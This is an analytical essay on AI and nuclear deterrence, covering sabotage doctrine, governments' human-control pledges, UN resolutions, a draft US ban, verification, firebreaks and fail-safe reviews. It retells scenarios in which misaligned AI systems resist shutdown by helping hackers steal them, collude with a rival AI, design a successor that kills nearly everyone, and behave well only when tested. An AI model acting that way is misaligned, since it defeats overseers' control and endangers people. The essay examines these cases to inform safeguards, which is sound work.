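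One weakness is that AI development has no clear red line. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a country can make its training runs a little bigger every month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague limits can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more across the border if it were sure NATO never would.

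*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the proposal also requires AI projects to have computer security strong enough to keep their models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. Few companies would choose to stay that exposed, and they might not be able to keep terrorists out without also keeping out rival governments.

Sabotage might be unnecessary. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a slight lead would be decisive. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, who could keep the gap small by stealing its models.

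Sabotage is also in tension with nuclear deterrence. China would have little reason to bomb a data centre if it trusted its nuclear weapons to protect it from an American superintelligence. Without that trust, it would have to worry about how the United States would respond to the bombing. MAIM therefore makes most sense to a government that thinks its nuclear deterrent works now but will soon stop working.

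Sabotage could be even more dangerous among AI systems. A government can lose a data centre and still command its missiles. But if an AI system controls the missiles, a hacker who slows down the data centre it runs on may be giving a limited warning or starting a disarming attack, and the system would have little time to find out which.

### If AI systems held the weapons

An AI system with its own industry might fear retaliation less than a government does, because its surviving copies could rebuild. If such a system valued its losses from retaliation at 50 instead of 1,000, the prize needed to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success would fall from 122 to 17. In the comments under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author agreed that a system that could restore itself would be willing to attack with a smaller lead.

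An AI system could also make a first strike harder by putting a copy of itself on each submarine, with orders to retaliate if it lost contact with the others. An enemy would then gain little by cutting the command links. But every copy would have launch authority, so a single faulty one could start a war.

Speed would also have mixed effects. The strategist James Johnson, whom Payne cites, argues that AI could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear crises under control, because decisions would come faster and rivals couldn't follow the machines' reasoning. But a missile would still take about 30 minutes to arrive. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that work 60 times faster than people. Half an hour would be like 30 hours for them, so they could consider many more explanations for a warning and exchange thousands of messages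 with the other side. However, radar and satellites would not deliver evidence any faster, and more time to think is little help if the data are wrong. A cyberattack could also be over in seconds, so each system would have a reason to prepare automatic responses.

Identifying an attacker gets harder as the number of nuclear powers grows. If only two systems have nuclear weapons, a nuclear attack on one must have come from the other. With nine, the victim of an attack from a submarine would have eight suspects, and one of them might have attacked to start a war between two others. The RAND exercise with the hijacked cars and drones showed how important it is to identify the right culprit. Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay secret, which makes it hard to deter them by threatening to retaliate.

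### How the number of holders matters

More holders of nuclear weapons could mean much more risk. Suppose each pair of holders has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of fighting an accidental nuclear war. With *n* holders there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of holders.

| Holders | Pairs | Chance of at least one accidental war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
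| 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 9 | 36 | 16% |
| 20 | 190 | 61% |

For nine holders, the calculation is 1 − 0.9999^(36 × 50). Nine holders would have to reduce the risk for each pair to 1 in 360,000 a year to be as safe as two.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the example rests on strong assumptions. It gives every pair the same risk, though Britain and France are much less likely to fight each other than India and Pakistan are. It keeps the risk constant for 50 years, while real risks rise in crises and may fall as holders learn. It also treats the pairs as independent, although a war between two holders could draw in the others, and one faulty AI model used by several holders could cause several false alarms at once.

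The example also assumes that accidents happen between pairs. If they came mainly from faults inside each holder's own warning system, the risk would still rise with the number of holders, but more slowly. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of starting a war by mistake. Two holders would again have a 0.5 per cent chance of war over 50 years, but nine would have about 2 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if accidents happened between pairs.

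### Alliances and treaties between AI systems

Counting the holders of nuclear weapons is harder when AI systems can copy themselves and merge. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned American system called Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. It then allies with China's leading AI, Deep-1. To prevent betrayal, the two build a joint system out of hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves. Agent-4 later publishes itself online and offers to help several dozen governments.

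The story describes a real problem for deterrence, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. If the same AI system controlled the arsenals of five countries, those countries might look like rivals until they attacked together. A sixth country might have enough submarines to survive an attack by any one of them, but not by all five.

AI systems might also negotiate treaties. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that rivals could appoint an AI arbiter that both sides understood and give it the power to enforce an agreement. This could solve the problem of broken promises, since the arbiter would still hold a state to the agreement after it pulled ahead. The essay concedes that today's AI is far from earning that much trust.

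In one of AI 2027's two endings, such a treaty goes badly wrong. By 2029, the United States and China both have large AI-designed arsenals and are close to war. Their AI systems negotiate a peace agreement under which both countries will replace those systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. New chips will shut down if anyone tries to run a different AI on them. But both original systems are misaligned, and they have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. In 2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

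The AI systems in this scenario merge to avoid a war that could have destroyed them both. The treaty fails only for the people who believed it was their agreement. While the two systems were rivals, each had some reason to expose the other's deception, but they lost that reason when they merged.

Consensus-1 also appears as an enforcer in the 2026 scenario. One reader discussing *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* on LessWrong expected Consensus-1's robot police to punish anyone who broke the treaty. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, called it an illusion that people would still be in charge. That objection is hard to answer because an arbiter that could force nuclear-armed AI systems to obey could also force everyone else to.

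A more limited treaty could avoid this by using AI only for inspections. An AI inspector could check how many launchers each side had and report the number without revealing where they were. Each side would keep its second-strike capability and have less reason to suspect that the other was secretly preparing to disarm it. But both would have to be sure that the inspector wasn't passing the locations to the other side.

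## What would keep launch decisions in human hands?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear use. But they mean different things by "human control", and none has offered the others a way to check that it is keeping its promise.

### What each government has promised

The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collects the statements. The table gives the main ones. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

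| State | Statement | Wording | What people would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Information and execution |
| United States | Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
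| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |
| United States and China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | People "take the ultimate responsibility" and weapons are "under human control" | Weapons in general |
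| Russia | Report to the same treaty conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | The weapons |
| United Kingdom, France and United States | Joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information and execution |
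| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

The Association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea to keep humans in control of launch decisions. Israel could hardly make one publicly, since it has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation suggests that it might not leave those decisions to humans.

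### Controlling the decision, or what informs it

The Biden–Xi wording and the Indian wording would both allow the earlier scenario, in which a president approved one of three options that AI had ranked, because a person made the decision. Only the kind of promise in the 2022 joint paper addresses de facto delegation, because it would also require people to be involved in every action "critical to informing" the president, such as judging whether the warning was real.

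Its weak point is the word "critical", because each state decides for itself which actions count as critical. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy, quotes the head of STRATCOM, who told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's work, including its analysis of vast streams of data. An officer might check every result of that analysis and still not know what the software had discarded.

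The wording of the American promise has also changed. In 2022 it covered all critical actions, and in 2026 it became a human in the loop "in all cases". The new wording could be stronger, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaker, because a single officer somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

A dead hand is another useful test of these promises. If a president switched on an automatic system during a crisis and it later launched by itself, the government could argue that a person had made the decision in advance. That would be much harder to argue if the promise also covered executing the launch. Russia's wording, "decisive role", would probably permit Perimeter, in which a duty crew takes the last step. China's "ultimate responsibility" is looser still, since a leader can take responsibility for something a machine decided.

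Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear state to adopt it, though this falls short of a promise about its own weapons. But it did endorse a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea that includes the broader wording about informing and executing launch decisions.

Russia told the UN that it opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them. That position suits a state that wants few limits, but the complaint about definitions is fair. The United States has also backed away from firm wording. Kimball notes that the 2023 draft of its declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, and that the current version doesn't.

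### What happened at the UN

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

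Several of these governments had already promised human control, but the resolution goes further than most of their promises. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out AI that can "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The United States voted against this resolution and another on military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes American diplomats objecting that the second could lead to "a global governance regime".

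The vote suggests that nuclear states want to decide for themselves what human control means. It doesn't show that any of them plans to automate launch. Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution still matters as a platform for further talks, and it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. It isn't clear whether a second vote has followed.

Other talks have achieved less. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which five nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball says those five states removed every passage that would have committed them to begin negotiations. In November, a conference on autonomous weapons ended with a promise to discuss the issue further within two years. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), around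 100 countries wanted regulation, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed it.

At a U.N. conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

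The United States and China have made a little more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to improve communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers conventional war as well, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

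### A ban in American law

Congress could make the American promise harder to drop. At present, Section 1638 only states a policy, and a president can replace a posture review. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If this became law, breaking it would require the cooperation of officers, engineers and contractors, some of whom might refuse.

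The draft would not ban AI from choosing targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill, but the committee didn't include it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have manual controls and records of how they select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that these systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

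The ban is not yet law. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would create a Defense Department-wide programme for reporting AI failures. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

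If the ban passed, members of Congress could question commanders and send auditors with security clearances. Foreign governments couldn't do either, and they would know that a later Congress might repeal the ban. The ban would prevent one country from deliberately handing launch decisions to AI, but a president could still rely on AI for everything except the final decision, and an AI system could still try to seize the weapons.

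### Could anyone check a treaty against automated launch?

Kimball wants the nuclear states to commit jointly to human control over any use of nuclear weapons, in a binding agreement if possible. Each state would then need some way to know that the others were keeping to the commitment.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts from either side can confirm. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. The missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from them. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside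 neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that most experts would accept.

The freeze on long-range launchers that Kimball proposes would be much easier to verify than a limit on launch software. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 of these launchers, and China has about 550, including empty silos. Satellite images show how many silos a country has, but not whether its launch software requires a person's approval.

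A government would have the same difficulty proving that it hadn't automated its weapons as proving that it had, and it might have to repeat the proof after every software update.

A treaty could instead require safeguards that inspectors can see. States might agree to fit every launch centre with switches that two people must turn by hand, and to allow visits at short notice. The visits couldn't rule out a hidden bypass, and Russia would probably object to the switches, since its General Staff can reportedly bypass the launch crews. Alternatively, states might agree to store warheads apart from missiles, as China mostly does.

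A treaty banning automatic launch systems would make them less useful for blackmail even if nobody could fully check compliance, because a leader who boasted about having one would be admitting a violation. The treaty would do much less against a secret system meant to reassure its owners, such as Perimeter.

A treaty requiring hand-operated switches would protect against seizure by a misaligned AI system mainly through the switches themselves. They would get in the system's way, provided they physically interrupted the circuit and didn't just send a signal to a computer. The treaty itself binds governments, so it would give the system no reason to hold back.

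### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on more technical limits, which they call firebreaks, after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to list specific measures, test them in exercises based on the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the measures would work there.

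Kimball's speech gives examples of safeguards. He says AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. Nobody should use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to pick new ones after a nuclear war has begun. He also says command systems should automatically block any step leading to nuclear use unless a person has approved it.

A barrier that requires human approval for a launch could be much simpler than an AI with a blocking key, which has to judge whether an attack is real. The barrier only has to confirm that an authorised person has approved, which an ordinary coded lock can do. But because it checks only for approval, it would also allow a launch that was approved because of a false warning.

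Physical separation is the most useful of these ideas against seizure. If the warning software runs on its own network and an officer reads the result aloud to the emergency conference, a system that takes over the software can falsify the result but can't launch anything. A state's own engineers could check this by tracing the cables and radio links and looking for laptops or storage drives that move between networks. The state would be less willing to admit foreign inspectors, because a map of the connections would show an attacker where to cut them.

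The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction. Fujimoto and Benz describe its plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI helping to interpret the data. One of the plan's five main tasks is to integrate it with nuclear command. Kimball warns that misconfigured software for conventional operations could then cause an accidental nuclear launch, and that an enemy's cyberattack on conventional systems might look like an attack on the nuclear ones. The military has a reason to accept these risks, since shared networks give commanders more ways to send a message when some links fail. A firebreak would therefore reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, but increase the risk that a valid launch order doesn't get through.

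The proposed ban on AI in targeting would rule out the help that Ford hopes AI could give a president in limiting civilian deaths. But it would also prevent AI from determining which options a president sees, and that influence seems the larger danger while nobody can test such software in a real nuclear war. Auditors could compare the war plans with records of the software that planners used, but nobody outside the government could see either.

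### Fail-safe reviews

A state can look for weaknesses at home without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause the weapons to be used. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick.

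The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, calls for a new kind of review in every nuclear state. Williams argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central to decisions. AI may undermine all three assumptions. The people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need both groups.

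Williams would also have reviewers look beyond the command system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. This wider scope makes the reviews the best available tool against gradual reliance on AI, which may develop without anyone planning it and which no treaty text describes. Reviewers could trace each piece of information that reaches a president and mark every point where AI filtered or summarised it. A government might discover this way that three intelligence reports had all come from the same model. Reviewers could also run exercises that test for de facto delegation.

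Other countries would have to take the results on trust. A government could announce that it had held a review and explain its methods without revealing the weaknesses it found. Kimball also proposes regular reports to a standing international group of experts, along with independent audits. Fujimoto and Benz recommend similar openness, known as confidence-building measures, for states that aren't ready to accept limits. Such reports could be false, but preparing them would force officials to find out where their own forces used AI.

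A review can't stop a leader who wants to automate launch. It may also miss a misaligned AI system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Reviewers could partly protect against this by assuming that each AI tool is hostile, whatever its test results, and looking for launch orders or false warnings it could produce alone.

### A second source and more time

One safeguard against a misleading AI system is a warning channel that uses no AI at any stage. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two alarms that passed through the same faulty model meant only a 1 per cent chance of a real attack. If an equally accurate radar were added, with operators using older equipment without AI, all three alarms would sound together in about 970 periods with a real attack and about 10 without one, out of every billion. The chance of a real attack when all three sounded would return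 to 99 per cent.

Keeping such a channel costs money and requires crews who can still read the data unaided. A government could test the channel by switching off the AI during exercises. Other governments could see the radar by satellite, but they couldn't see what software its operators used.

Information from other countries would also help. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warnings of missile launches, but it never opened. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could serve a similar purpose if officials can use it within minutes. They would need a way to confirm who they are talking to, because an AI system able to fake a missile warning might also fake a voice on the phone. A false story spread slowly through many sources would be even harder to expose.

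Extra sources are of little use if nobody has time to consult them. Suppose officers expose half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes. After ten minutes a quarter would still look real, and after half an hour only 1 in 64 would. By then the reported missiles would have landed or failed to appear, so officers would know whether the alarm was real.

Kimball therefore wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation and to declare that their weapons are only for deterring nuclear attack. This would weaken the case for AI, because leaders would have less need for an instant summary and a state confident that it could strike back later would have little use for a dead hand. But it would disadvantage states whose weapons might not survive a first strike, which are also the states most tempted to automate.

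American plans may be moving partly in this direction. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an August NBC News report on the Pentagon official in charge of a new nuclear strategy. He wants to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in one massive strike, which could ease the fear of a disarming attack. But he also wants more options for using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war.

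Inspectors could check physical delays, such as warheads in storage or a missile part that takes hours to install, but they couldn't check a promise to wait, which a president could break in a minute. In a crisis, however, each side might rush to undo the delays before the other did, much as Schelling feared that disarmed states would rush to rebuild their weapons. A delay would also give people a chance to question a forged launch order, though it would do little against an AI system that had already won those people over.

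### What AI companies can do

AI developers could ban the use of their models in nuclear command. They can partly enforce this when customers run the models on the developers' computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that in September 2026 Anthropic published evidence that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities.

That ability mostly disappears once a government runs the model on a classified network. The company may not see how officers use it, and even if the contract allows audits, they would need the customer's cooperation. A state can also train its own model or download a published one. A company's refusal would therefore be more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

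Companies also change their rules. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and the American nuclear weapons laboratories now use its models. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Kimball doubts that we can rely on the heads of AI companies, who profit from selling AI, though he thinks they have a moral duty to help. At the meeting in Italy where he spoke, participants including senior people from AI companies called on governments and developers "to act now". A law that applied to every supplier would at least keep a careful company from losing business to a less careful rival.

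Developers matter most for preventing a misaligned AI system from seizing nuclear weapons. Locks, treaties and reviews can make that harder, but only the people who train a system can try to give it different aims. In July 2026, though, leaders of several large AI companies warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. Until developers can show that they can keep control, nuclear states would be safer if they assumed, when designing launch systems, that any AI connected to them might be hostile.
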